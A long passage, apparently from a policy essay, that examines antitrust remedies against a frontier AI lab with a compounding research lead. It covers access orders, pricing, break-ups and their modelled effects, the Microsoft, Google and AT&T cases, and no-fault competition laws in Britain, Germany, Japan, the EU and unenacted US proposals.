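Microsoft's 2002 settlement shows how hard it can be to make a company explain its technology. The company had to license the protocols (rules for exchanging messages) that Windows computers used to work with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows as smoothly. Many of these protocols had no complete written description, because Microsoft's engineers could work from the source code. The early documents were so poor that in 2006 the company agreed to rewrite them. This part of the settlement was due to end in 2007, but Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended it until May 2011.

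Page and Childers concluded in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007) that the protocol programme had taken up much of the enforcement effort and done little for competition. Few licensees brought products to market, and by then much of the industry had moved to internet-based software that did not need the protocols.

The European Commission's 2004 order covered similar information and led to a dispute over price. Microsoft first asked for 3.87 per cent of a licensee's product revenue for patents and another 2.98 per cent for the secret information. In October 2007, after losing in court, it cut the patent charge to 0.4 per cent and the charge for the secret information to a single payment of €10,000. The Commission later fined it €899 million for the earlier prices, and the EU's General Court reduced the fine to €860 million.

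The order did some good at the new price. The volunteers who write Samba, free software that lets other systems work with Windows networks, obtained the documents in December 2007. Five years later, and almost nine years after the Commission's order, they released a version that could do the job of Microsoft's directory server, which manages the users and computers on a network. The documents were still useful because the protocols had changed slowly, whereas AI training methods might be out of date within nine months.

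Automated research would remove one obstacle that Microsoft's licensees faced, the lack of written records. Microsoft never had full written accounts of its protocols, but AI agents record what they do as they work, so a lab would have such accounts of its experiments. Followers could use their own agents to read these records, though it would be difficult to work out which ones mattered.

### Whether labs would keep investing

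Google argues that sharing orders will "discourage competitors from building their own products" (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court worried that a duty to share could weaken the incentive to invest for the monopolist, the rival or both. A follower might stop paying for its own research if it could rent the leader's, and the leader might stop building better internal models if it had to hand them over, which would hurt everyone who would have benefited from those models.

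Historical evidence suggests that forced licensing does less damage to research than this. Scherer found in a 1977 study that American companies under compulsory licensing orders did not spend less on research than comparable companies. Bell Labs also went on to invent a great deal after a 1956 consent decree required Bell to license its patents. But telephone regulators let Bell recover its research costs from its customers, a guarantee that no AI lab has. Most of these orders also concerned patents on products the companies already sold. A lab that builds an internal model to outrun its rivals does so to gain a lead, so an order to share the model at once would remove much of the reason to build it.

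The order could come with a delay. Suppose a leader had to give followers access to each internal model six months after its own staff began using it. The leader would have exclusive use of each model for six months, and followers' research tools would never be more than six months older than the leader's. If the leader's lead was shorter than six months, the order would have no effect, so overestimating the lead would do little harm. But if AI research became self-sustaining, capabilities could grow enormously in six months, and the delay would have to be shortened when the leader valued it most.

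Limits on use could counter a follower's incentive to do less research. The Google judgment requires recipients to show that they plan to compete, and it reduces the share of queries they can borrow. An AI order could similarly require a follower to keep spending on its own research. That would be reasonable for a large lab, but it could exclude the kind of small companies that gained most from Bell's patents.

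### What to charge

Access to an internal model has no market price, and the methods of setting one give very different answers. Suppose answering each follower's requests costs the leader $10 million a month. The model cost $600 million to train, and the leader and four followers will share its use equally for a year.

- At the extra cost of supply, the follower pays $10 million a month and nothing towards training.
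- If it also pays a fifth of the training cost, spread over the year, it pays $20 million.
- If it must also make up for profits that the leader loses to a stronger competitor, and those come to $200 million a month, it pays $220 million.

The first price would attract every follower but leave the leader to pay for all the training. The last would fully protect the leader's incentive, but few followers would buy because they would be charged the whole value of catching up. The second looks like the best starting point, though the leader would argue for including the cost of the failed experiments that led to the model, which could multiply the bill several times.

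Mehta required Google to supply data at marginal cost but allowed it to charge for search results at the rate its other syndication customers pay, since a lower rate would undercut other companies that sell results. A lab that already sold a similar model could follow the second rule by charging followers no more than it charges its best customers. For a model the lab had never sold, the authority would have to work from the lab's own cost figures, and the Commission's experience with Microsoft suggests that an argument over price can last for years.

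### Supervising a product that changes every few weeks

In Trinko the Supreme Court warned that no court should impose "a duty to deal that it cannot explain or adequately and ...". Mehta quoted the warning and wrote that he was "wary" of refereeing the details. But he gave Google a broad right to object, and he doubted the two sides' assurance that they would bring him only their most important disputes. Another American judge has already asked for monthly reports on a three-year order about Google's Android app store, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

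An order that set a standard instead of naming a model would not need amending after each release. It might require the leader to give followers whatever model most of its own researchers use, on the same day and at the same speed. Inspectors would check which model the lab's staff were using, which is simpler than judging which model is best.

The leader could still get around the standard by putting its best improvements into the software around the model, such as the tools that let agents run experiments, or by reserving a stronger version for a small team. The committee's experts would need to work inside the lab and know the field well, and most people with that knowledge work for the labs. Microsoft's settlement had a similar committee, with full-time staff who tested the documents, and making them usable still took years.

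### Models that are dangerous to hand over

Some models could help attackers break into computers or make biological weapons, so an order to share them could conflict with a developer's limits on who can use them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. An order to supply every qualified competitor would have overridden that choice, and each new user would have added to the risk of a leak or misuse.

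The danger depends greatly on the form of access. A lab that gives access through an interface can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. It could block questions about pathogens and still let a rival use the model to write research code. Harmful uses are harder to block in computer security, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Weights are the most dangerous thing to share, since anyone who holds them can train the safeguards away. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target. If five holders each had an independent 2 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be nearly 10 per cent.

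A leader might also exaggerate the danger to avoid sharing, so it should not be the only judge. The Google judgment partly addresses this, since the Justice Department and the states, not Google, decide whether a recipient is a risk to national security. But an AI order would also need someone to assess the model, probably a government body that tests AI systems. If Anthropic had been under such an order in April, that body could have allowed access for followers with good security and delayed it for the others.

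The security objection is weaker for the labs closest to the leader. A follower three months behind will probably have a model with similar abilities soon, and it already has to protect its own dangerous models, so early access adds fairly little risk. Access would help a lab two years behind much more, but the risk would also be much greater.

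## Would splitting up the leader restore competition?

An order to share models or data keeps the leader whole, so someone has to check for years that it is sharing properly. A break-up could need less checking, since each part would have its own reasons to compete. The Justice Department argued this when it asked a court to split up Google's advertising business, warning that rules on conduct alone would require Google to act "contrary to its economic incentives" under court supervision. For an AI lab, much would depend on how the company was divided.

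### Three ways to divide a lab

| Where the cut falls | What both sides could have a copy of | What a court would have to divide |
|---|---|---|
| One lab into two rival labs | Weights, code, training data, records of experiments | Chips, staff, customer contracts, cash |
| The lab from its cloud or chip business | Software that runs the models on the company's own chips | Data centres, chip supply, engineers who work for both |
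| Research from products | Weights of the models on sale, and the code that serves them to customers | Staff, revenue, and the chips that research and customers now share |

Only the first cut creates a new rival at the frontier. Courts have found this kind of split impractical before. In 1953 the government asked a judge to divide United Shoe Machinery, which dominated the market for shoemaking machines, into three companies. He refused because the company had one factory, one set of tools and one laboratory, and wrote that "it takes no Solomon to see" that it could not be split into three viable companies.

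An AI lab would be easier to divide in one respect, because its most valuable assets are files that both halves could have within days. If agents do most of the research, copying the model would also give each half the same researchers. Human researchers are harder to divide. California, where several of the leading labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a court could assign a researcher to one half but couldn't stop her from moving to the other a month later.

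Separating a lab from its cloud business is an option only where one company owns both. Google has a leading lab, a large cloud business and its own chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. A cloud company with no lab of its own would have less reason to keep chips from the leader's competitors. But the separated lab could rent the same chips back and continue its research as before.

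Separating research from products would leave the research loop intact, because the internal model, the agents and the records would go to the research company. That company would earn money by licensing models and would have no coding tool of its own to protect, which would help customers such as Cursor, but it could still keep its best model for itself.

### Half the chips, 71 per cent of the speed

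Suppose, purely for illustration, that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so that a lab needs four times as many chips to work twice as fast. If a court splits the leader into two labs with half the chips each, each one works at √0.5, or about 71 per cent, of the original lab's speed.

Suppose also that the leader starts six months ahead, where a month means the progress the undivided leader makes in a month. The table shows the lead over a follower that the undivided leader, or each half after a split, would have two years later.

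| | Follower works at 60% of the leader's old speed | Follower works at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays whole | 15.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Leader splits in two | 8.6 months | 3.8 months |

After the split, customers can choose between two leading labs, but the follower at 60 per cent still loses ground, though more slowly. The follower at 80 per cent is now faster than either half and would draw level after about five and a half years. By then the fastest lab in the industry would be working at 80 per cent of the speed the old leader could have sustained.

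The square root is a guess, and the result depends on it. If speed grew only with the fourth root of computing power, each half would work at 84 per cent of the original leader's speed and outpace both followers. If speed were proportional to computing power, each half would work at 50 per cent and be slower than both. Automation probably makes the relationship closer to proportional, because the same chips run the experiments and the agents that design them.

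The halves would also duplicate some work. If a final training run takes 10 per cent of the undivided lab's research compute, which is about OpenAI's share in 2024, the lab has 90 per cent left for experiments. Each half would start with 50 per cent and use 10 on the same run, leaving 40 for experiments. Its speed would then be √(40/90), or about 67 per cent, of the undivided lab's.

The comparison so far assumes that each lab's speed is fixed. If AI research sustained itself, each lab's speed would rise with its own progress, and this feedback would widen whatever gap the split had left. Both halves would pull away from the 60 per cent follower at an increasing rate. The 80 per cent follower would overtake them sooner than in the table and then pull away itself, so the court would have replaced one runaway leader with another.

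One half could also pull ahead of the other. They would start with identical weights and code, but one would probably find a good training method first or attract more of the best staff. If that put it a month ahead and the gap doubled every year, it would be eight months ahead after three years. The industry would then have a single leader again, but one slower than the company before the split. An even split would be hard to arrange anyway, because the half with the better customer contracts would have more money for chips.

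### What a court would have to find

In June 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software. The appeals court overturned the order the next year, partly because the judge had not held an evidentiary hearing on remedies. It also held that a break-up requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly than a finding of liability does, a test American courts still use.

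The test is stricter because a break-up is meant to end the monopoly altogether, including any part the company won fairly. Courts have traditionally ordered break-ups against monopolies built by mergers, where they can undo the purchases.

In the Google Search case, Google argued that the test required proof that it would have lost its monopoly without the unlawful contracts. Judge Mehta rejected this in his September 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He thought nobody could reconstruct how search would have developed without the contracts, and noted that even Google's economist did not claim to. He instead used a sliding scale, under which a harsher remedy requires stronger evidence that the conduct maintained the monopoly.

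This test nearly rules out breaking up a lab whose lead came from research. In the earlier example of a leader twelve months ahead, two months of the lead came from unlawful contracts. On Mehta's scale, that could justify a ban on the contracts and perhaps some sharing, but a court would be very unlikely to split the company over a sixth of its lead. If all twelve months came from research, the court could not order any remedy.

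A court could order the sale of a cloud business somewhat more easily than the sale of the lab itself. The Supreme Court has allowed orders to sell property that a company acquired lawfully and then used in an illegal scheme, such as the big film studios' cinemas in 1948. If a group used its data centres to deprive rival labs of computing power, a judge could order it to sell the data centres on that basis, provided the causal evidence was strong enough.

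The strict test may also apply to some access orders. In 2002 the judge who took over the Microsoft case treated free disclosure of Microsoft's technology as a forced sale. She found the causal link too weak to justify that and let Microsoft charge a reasonable royalty. An order to give a rival the leader's weights for free might face the same objection.

European law has no identical causation test, but it also treats break-ups as a last resort. After finding an infringement, the European Commission can order a break-up only if no rule on the company's conduct would work as well, or if such a rule would burden the company more. Under the regulation, a break-up is proportionate only where the company's structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated infringement. A lab that signed unlawful supply contracts could sign them again whatever its structure, so the Commission would normally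 just ban the contracts.

### Why Google kept Chrome

The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which sends 20 per cent of American searches to Google by default. The evidence of harm was strong. He found that Google's contracts had kept the market from changing, and in 13 months Google collected as much data on searches and clicks as Microsoft would in 17.5 years.

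After two trials, Judge Mehta could not find that Google's dominance was "sufficiently attributable to its illegal conduct" to justify a sale of Chrome, because Google also had the best search engine, thousands of skilled engineers and a record of good business decisions. A leading lab would have a better argument than Google did, because it could point to internal records of research that its rivals had not matched.

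Mehta had other reasons for refusing to order the sale of Chrome. The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail. Google's control of the default in Chrome was not one of the violations, and the government's own economist expected the sale to move only about 7 per cent of the market to rivals. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned the American market. Chrome also relies on Google for sign-in, data storage, security and much else, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could recreate these without making the browser worse.

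He said less about Android. The government wanted a sale of Google's phone operating system if competition had not improved substantially after five years, but it offered no evidence that a sale was feasible. The government's economist agreed that the idea "seemed to go too far". For a fast-growing AI lead, a fallback like this would be attractive because the court could wait to see whether the lead faded before ordering a split. But the enforcer would have to prove at the start that the later split would work.

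The Justice Department and the states appealed against the remedies on 3 February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Their main request is for the appeals court to consider banning Google from paying to be the default search engine, rather than for the sale (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). Without a ban, the states argue, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The same argument would apply to a lab that spent the revenue from an unlawful contract on chips for its next model.

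The January hearing therefore seems unlikely to revive the proposed sale of Chrome, but it could still change the law on break-ups. If the appeals judges adopted the stricter reading of causation that Google urged on Mehta, an enforcer would have to prove what the market would have looked like without the violation, which Mehta considered practically impossible.

### The advertising exchange

A second judge refused to break up Google in September 2026, in a case that looked more promising for the government. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found in April 2025 that Google unlawfully monopolised some of the technology that sells advertising space on websites. Google owns DFP, software that publishers use to manage advertising space, and AdX, an exchange that auctions the space while a page loads and takes a 20 per cent fee. Google had unlawfully tied together the two products that the government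 wanted to separate.

The government asked for a sale of AdX, publication of the code that picks the winner of DFP's final auction, and, if necessary, a sale of the rest of DFP. Brinkema rejected all three, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). She did so even though she accepted that a remedy should aim to end an unlawful monopoly, a point the Department of Justice (2026) stresses in its account of the ruling. Mehta had left open whether a remedy should have that aim.

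The judge thought rivals could compete if Google's ad exchange, AdX, sent its bids to their ad servers in real time, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Google must also stop requiring publishers to use AdX and its own ad server together, and a monitor will watch the company for six years, not the 15 the government wanted. Digiday's *Can adland realistically reduce its reliance on Google’s vertically integrated ad stack?* reports that Google has about 15 months to connect AdX to Prebid, a free bidding system that many publishers use.

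Her doubts during the trial were mostly practical. According to Digiday, she questioned whether AdX had a credible buyer, since an obvious one such as Microsoft would face an antitrust review. She also expected appeals to delay any forced sale for years, while the market changed too fast for anyone to predict. A buyer for a lab's cloud business would also be hard to find, because most companies that could afford it have AI ambitions too. Splitting a lab in two would need no buyer, since its shareholders could receive shares in both halves. But the halves would then start with the same owners, which would give them less reason to compete with each other.

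AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* reports that the head of one publishers' association saw an advantage in the outcome, because the new rules bring relief immediately, whereas a break-up would have meant years of appeals and more years to carry out. That speed would matter even more against a compounding lead.

Google said it would appeal the finding that it broke the law, and in September the Justice Department left open an appeal against the refusal to break the company up, according to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by American agencies to break up big technology companies, two against Google and the FTC's against Meta. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

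### What the AT&T break-up did for innovation

The best evidence that a break-up can help innovation comes from the break-up of AT&T. On 1 January 1984, seven regional companies took over its local telephone networks. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its equipment maker Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The settlement required the regional companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and barred them from making equipment. The country's biggest buyers of telephone equipment therefore no longer belonged to a company that sold it.

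*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) measured the effect with patents. It found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by about 19 per cent after the break-up, relative to a comparison group that the break-up had not affected. The increase came from companies outside the old Bell System, and the inventions also became more varied.

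This fits the lack of gains in telecommunications after the 1956 settlement, when Bell was still the main buyer of equipment. After 1984, outsiders who invented a better telephone exchange had someone to sell it to. The result is less certain than a single percentage suggests, because a patent count is a poor measure of how important each invention was, and a comparison group can't account for every change specific to telecommunications, such as the spread of optical fibre and digital switching in the same years.

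Most of this does not apply to splitting an AI lab in two. The regional companies served different territories, so the break-up did not make them compete for the same customers. It also left most of Bell Labs together, so it does not show what happens when a court divides a research organisation and its equipment. The extra inventions came from outsiders who gained access to customers, not from the separated parts.

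The evidence fits the other two ways of splitting the leader better. An independent cloud business would resemble a regional telephone company, because it could serve any lab that paid. An independent product company could buy models from whichever lab had the best one. Either split would help followers if the leader's ownership had been keeping them out. If they were behind only because the leader's research was better, customers and suppliers would mostly still choose the leader.

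### Lost scale against a second leader

Splitting the lab in two would still have some benefits that the AT&T evidence doesn't cover. Two labs with equally good models would have to compete on price, and a customer that one of them cut off could go to the other. They would also pursue different lines of research, which matters if, as Goldstein and Salib argue, even experts can't tell which research will succeed.

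However, a split would slow progress at the frontier. Suppose the undivided lab's capabilities would double every year and each half would progress at 71 per cent of that speed. Each half's capabilities would then double every 17 months. After four years, the undivided lab would have improved sixteenfold and each half about sevenfold. A follower could make up some of the difference only if it was fast enough to pass both halves, and a follower that fast would already have been a serious competitor before the split.

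Splitting the leader into two equal labs would also make it harder for either to pause for safety reasons. A lab with a one-year lead can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. After a split, each lab would know that the other had the same model and could release it first.

A break-up looks most useful when the nearest follower is far behind and losing ground, since a competitor is then unlikely to appear any other way. But if the research loop is strong enough to leave everyone behind, losing scale would also do more harm, because each year of slower research would hold back the next. How much the public loses depends on what the undivided lab would have done with its lead. If it kept its best models internal and sold models only good enough to stay ahead of the follower, its customers might never see most of the sixteenfold improvement, and two competing halves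 could give them more from the sevenfold one.

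## Which laws allow intervention without any wrongdoing?

A lab whose whole lead came from research would have broken no law, so an authority could intervene only under a law that doesn't require wrongdoing. The table covers the main ones now in force.

| Law | Trigger | Time limits | Strongest remedy | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation (Enterprise Act 2002) | A feature of a market that harms competition | Study: 12 months. Investigation: 18, or 24 if extended. Remedies: 6, or 10 if extended | Forced sale | Sale of three BAA airports, among other cases |
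| UK strategic market status (2024 Act) | Entrenched power in a digital activity, plus strategic significance | 9 months to designate, or 12 if extended | Forced sale, after a second investigation | Google and Apple |
| Germany, section 32f (2023) | A significant and continuing disturbance of competition | Targets of 18 months for an inquiry and 18 more for remedies | Forced sale | First proceeding opened in 2025, on wholesale fuel |
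| Japan, monopolistic situations (1977) | High share, blocked entry, stubborn prices, and excessive profits or costs | None | Transfer of part of the business | Never used |
| EU Digital Markets Act (2022) | Size and user numbers in a listed service, or a market investigation | 45 working days to designate on size; about 12 months after an investigation; then 6 to comply | Forced sale, but only after repeated breaches | Seven gatekeepers |

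### Investigating a whole market

Britain's CMA can investigate a market without accusing any firm of wrongdoing. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of the market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. That feature can be how the market is divided among firms, or something that firms or their customers do. An independent panel then decides whether competition suffers and what to do about it.

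The best-known case is BAA, which owned seven British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted. It owned most of them because the government had privatised them as one company in 1987. In March 2009 the Competition Commission, which then ran these investigations, ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Glasgow or Edinburgh, so that the airports would have to compete for airlines. BAA challenged the order in court, and the last sale closed in early 2013, almost six years after the investigation began. Each airport already had its own runways, staff and customers, so splitting up BAA was much simpler than splitting up an AI lab would be.

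A more recent investigation covered cloud computing, which AI labs depend on. In July 2025, after nearly 22 months, a CMA panel concluded that competition was not working well and that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power. The panel recommended that the CMA consider designating both companies under a newer law but imposed no remedies, so neither company had to change anything when the investigation ended.

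An investigation of AI models would avoid some of the difficulties of a dominance case, because the panel would not need to find that a lab was dominant. It could treat the leader's refusal to license its best research model as the harmful feature and order the lab to give access. But the Act lets the panel weigh benefits to customers, including greater innovation, and the leader would argue that its research produces such innovation. The panel would also have to explain how a model that nobody can buy harms competition among the models on sale.

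Timing is also a problem. On the ordinary timetable, a market study followed by an investigation takes 30 months. In the earlier illustration, a three-month lead that doubled every year would have grown to about 17 months by then, before the CMA had begun to put any remedy in place. In May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill, which Mondaq's *King's Speech* describes as an attempt to improve the CMA's decision-making. The bill would have merged the two stages into a single review of 18 to 24 months, according to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026). Saving a year would have halved the lead the panel had to deal with.

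The bill would also have replaced the independent panels with sub-committees of the CMA's board. Lawyers and businesses objected that this would remove a "fresh pair of eyes". Travers Smith reports that Prime Minister Burnham's government appears to have shelved the bill because its priorities changed.

The bill also proposed that remedies should expire and that the CMA should review them every ten years. In August 2026 the CMA published a review of 33 remedies, about 60 per cent of those in force, and provisionally decided to remove 23 completely and parts of another four. Reviews every ten years would be far too infrequent for an order about AI models, which might need one every few months.

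Germany's law has a similar starting point. Under section 32f of its competition act, the federal cartel office first investigates a sector. If it finds a significant and continuing disturbance of competition that its other powers could not fix, it can require companies that contribute substantially to the problem to open up data or interfaces, or to run parts of their business separately. As a last resort, it can force a company to sell parts of its business.

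A disturbance counts as "continuing" only if it has lasted or recurred over three years and nothing suggests that it will probably end within the next two. This rule guards well against punishing a lead that is about to disappear, but it works badly for one that compounds. A three-month lead that doubled every year would have grown to two years by the time the office could call it continuing.

The conditions for a forced sale are stricter still. The office can order one only from a company that is dominant or that it has found to have paramount importance across markets. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft already have the second status, so Google's lab could qualify through its parent company, while OpenAI and Anthropic would need a new finding. The sale must raise at least half the value an auditor sets, and the German state pays the seller half the difference between that value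 and the sale price. If a business valued at €100 billion sold for €60 billion, the state would owe the seller €20 billion.

### Designating a powerful firm

The newer British law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, targets single firms by letting the CMA give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for example because it could extend its power into other activities. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. During the five years the designation lasts, the CMA can set rules for the firm, called conduct requirements, and after a further investigation it can order changes up to and including a forced sale.

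Parts of this Act fit a compounding lead well. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it judges whether a firm's power is entrenched, so it can consider a lead that is still growing. The Act's definition of a digital activity also includes work done for the purposes of an online service, which could cover a lab's internal research. A conduct requirement can stop a designated firm from carrying on its other activities in a way that would materially increase its power in the designated one. Read literally, that would cover a lab that uses an internal model to increase its power in coding agents.

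The CMA would still struggle to use that last provision against research alone. A conduct requirement must be proportionate and must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and an order to do less research would not obviously serve any of these. An order to offer rivals the same model on the same terms as the lab's own product teams would fit the Act better, at least for models the lab already sells. The five-year forecast could also weaken the CMA's case, since AI is hard to predict that far ahead and the leader's lawyers would point to how often the top model has changed.

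So far the CMA has designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms, all in October 2025. It left Google's Gemini assistant out of the search designation but said it would keep that decision under review.

Japan's rule is much harder to trigger. One company must supply more than half of a market worth over ¥100 billion a year, or two companies must supply more than three-quarters. Entry must be extremely difficult. Prices must have risen sharply, or hardly fallen, for a considerable time, given changes in demand and costs. The company must also make excessive profits or spend excessively on sales and administration. The Japan Fair Trade Commission can then order the company to transfer part of its business, unless this would sharply raise its costs or make it hard to keep up with foreign competitors.

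The drafters were thinking of manufacturers that had stopped competing on price. A lab with a large research lead could have falling prices and no profit, so the rule would not apply to it even if no rival could ever catch up. Japan's exception for international competitiveness would give the lab another defence, because almost any leading lab has strong competitors abroad.

### The Digital Markets Act

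The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses company size to avoid long arguments about market power. It lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets two conditions. The company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or be worth at least €75 billion. One of its listed services must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a set of rules, including a ban on using business customers' private data to compete with them.

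When the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) appeared in April, the Digital Markets Act covered 23 services from seven gatekeepers, none of them a virtual assistant or cloud service. The Act's list of service types does not include AI models as such. An AI assistant could qualify as a virtual assistant, which the Act defines as software that handles requests and, in doing so, gives access to other services or controls devices. The more ChatGPT does through other companies' apps, the better it fits this definition.

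ChatGPT would easily have enough users. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone. It did so under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law about illegal content and risks to the public, and the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law in August 2026. OpenAI will have to submit to yearly audits and share data with officials and approved researchers, but it will have no obligations to rival labs. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) takes the decision as confirmation that the law can cover services that did not exist when legislators wrote it. The DMA's definition of a virtual assistant may be as flexible.

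The Commission concluded in its April review that the DMA did not need amending. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many of those consulted wanted the Act to do more about AI and cloud computing. The Commission chose instead to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules, and it left the designation criteria unchanged. According to its Q&A, *DMA Review*, an AI feature inside a designated service is already covered, and the Commission will assess whether some separate AI services should count as virtual assistants. Adding AI models as a new category would require new legislation. The Commission can update the obligations more quickly, through a delegated act, which Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* mentions as a possible route for cloud services.

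The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the size thresholds, after a market investigation. It did this for the iPad's operating system in 2024 and is now considering it for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. According to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), the preliminary decision of June 2026 relied on the two companies' position as the largest cloud providers in the EU. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts their combined share of the European market at 55 per cent. The Commission opened the investigations in November 2025. A final decision was expected a year later, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, but in early December it was still pending. If it arrives by the new year, the companies will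 have until about the middle of 2027 to comply. That would be about 19 months after the investigations began, much quicker than an ordinary monopoly case.

Designation under the DMA would help followers that rent computing power. They could move between clouds more easily, and a cloud company with its own lab could not use rival labs' confidential data against them. But the DMA would not require a cloud company to sell a follower more chips.

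The DMA could do even less about a lead in internal research. An internal model has no users in the EU outside the lab, so it could never reach the 45 million threshold. The Commission can impose some of the Act's rules on a company that will foreseeably gain an entrenched position in the near future, but the company must still provide a listed service, and the rules would apply to that service. The Commission could stop OpenAI from favouring its other products in ChatGPT, for example, but could not make OpenAI share the model that its researchers use.

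The Act could even help a leader. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to let rival AI assistants use 11 features of Android that its own services can use, such as reading the screen and acting inside other apps. Six of the features must be open to any app, while Google may require certification for the other five (Bologa 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*). Google must publish draft terms by February 2027, though it has appealed. The order would help rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic reach customers, whether Google or one of them had the lead in AI research.

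The DMA's record so far is mixed. The European Commission, assessing its own law after only two years, says that more than 40 companies have used the new rules on moving data to build their services, and that achieving the same results case by case would have taken much longer. By April it had opened seven investigations into breaches, two of which had led to fines, on Apple and Meta. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million in two more, according to Macfarlanes. According to Infobae's *Consumidores europeos acusan a Microsoft, Apple y Meta* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC accused six gatekeepers in November of frequently breaking the rules, and said that several delay complying with the obligations that touch the core of their business. For an AI lab, that core would be its best model.

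### Acting before a market tips

In June 2020 the Commission consulted on a broader power, a "new competition tool", which would have let it impose remedies, including a forced sale, on a market with a structural problem without finding that anyone had broken the law. It considered four versions, two limited to dominant companies and two that applied to any market with the problem. One target was markets about to "tip", where one company's advantage reinforces itself until rivals can't recover. Of all the laws and proposals discussed here, the tool would have been the closest match for a compounding lead. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the DMA instead, and kept market investigations mainly to designate gatekeepers and update that Act.

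Some academics still argue for such a power. In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Lianos proposes that competition authorities adopt the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law that serious threats can justify action before anyone has proved the harm. He distinguishes risk, where the odds of each outcome are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and from ignorance, where even the possible outcomes are unknown. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs the odds. When they are unknown and the harm might be irreversible, Lianos would accept weaker evidence of a threat and would rather authorities sometimes intervene wrongly than miss a real danger. He would match remedies to how plausible and severe the threat is, and develop them step by step so that the authority learns as it goes.

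Research automation fits his description of uncertainty, since nobody has measured how fast a lab's lead grows. An authority that followed him might first make labs report how much of their research is automated, then suspend exclusive contracts, and order access to models only if the lead kept growing. This is nearly the opposite of Easterbrook's advice to err on the side of doing too little.

Caution can justify either intervening or holding back. An order that slows the leader may delay medicines as well as dominance, and the odds of that delay to medicines are also unknown. Lianos's insistence on proportion and small steps helps with orders that an authority can reverse, but much less with forced sales, the remedy that no-fault laws exist to make possible.

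### American proposals that never became law

The United States has no general no-fault law, though the idea had serious supporters for about twenty years. In 1959 two Harvard professors, the economist Carl Kaysen and the lawyer Donald Turner, published a draft statute against "undue market power". It presumed such power if one company had made at least half of a market's sales for five years, or if four or fewer companies had made 80 per cent. A court could then break up the companies even if they had done nothing wrong. But the draft exempted power that came almost entirely from economies of scale, lawful patents, or better products and processes, so a lab that led because of its research would have had a good defence.

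In 1968 a White House task force under Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago's law school, went further with a proposed Concentrated Industries Act. It would have applied to large markets where four or fewer firms had at least 70 per cent of sales, and reduced every firm with more than 15 per cent to no more than 12. If five AI labs each had 20 per cent of sales, any four would have 80 per cent, so the Act would have applied and required the industry to have at least nine firms. It would have treated the leader and the lab in fifth place alike, since it was meant for industries with a few large, secure firms. President Johnson left office without acting on the report. His successor, Richard Nixon, set up a task force led by the economist George Stigler, which declined to support the idea.

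Senator Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Industrial Reorganization Act in 1972 and again in 1973. His bill presumed monopoly power if a company's after-tax return averaged more than 15 per cent of its net worth over five consecutive years, if there had been no substantial price competition for three consecutive years, or if four or fewer firms made half of a market's sales. A new commission would have drawn up plans to reorganize seven industries, including computers, and a special court would have carried them out. A company could have defended itself by showing that a break-up would lose substantial economies of scale. Hart held hearings, but the bill never left committee.

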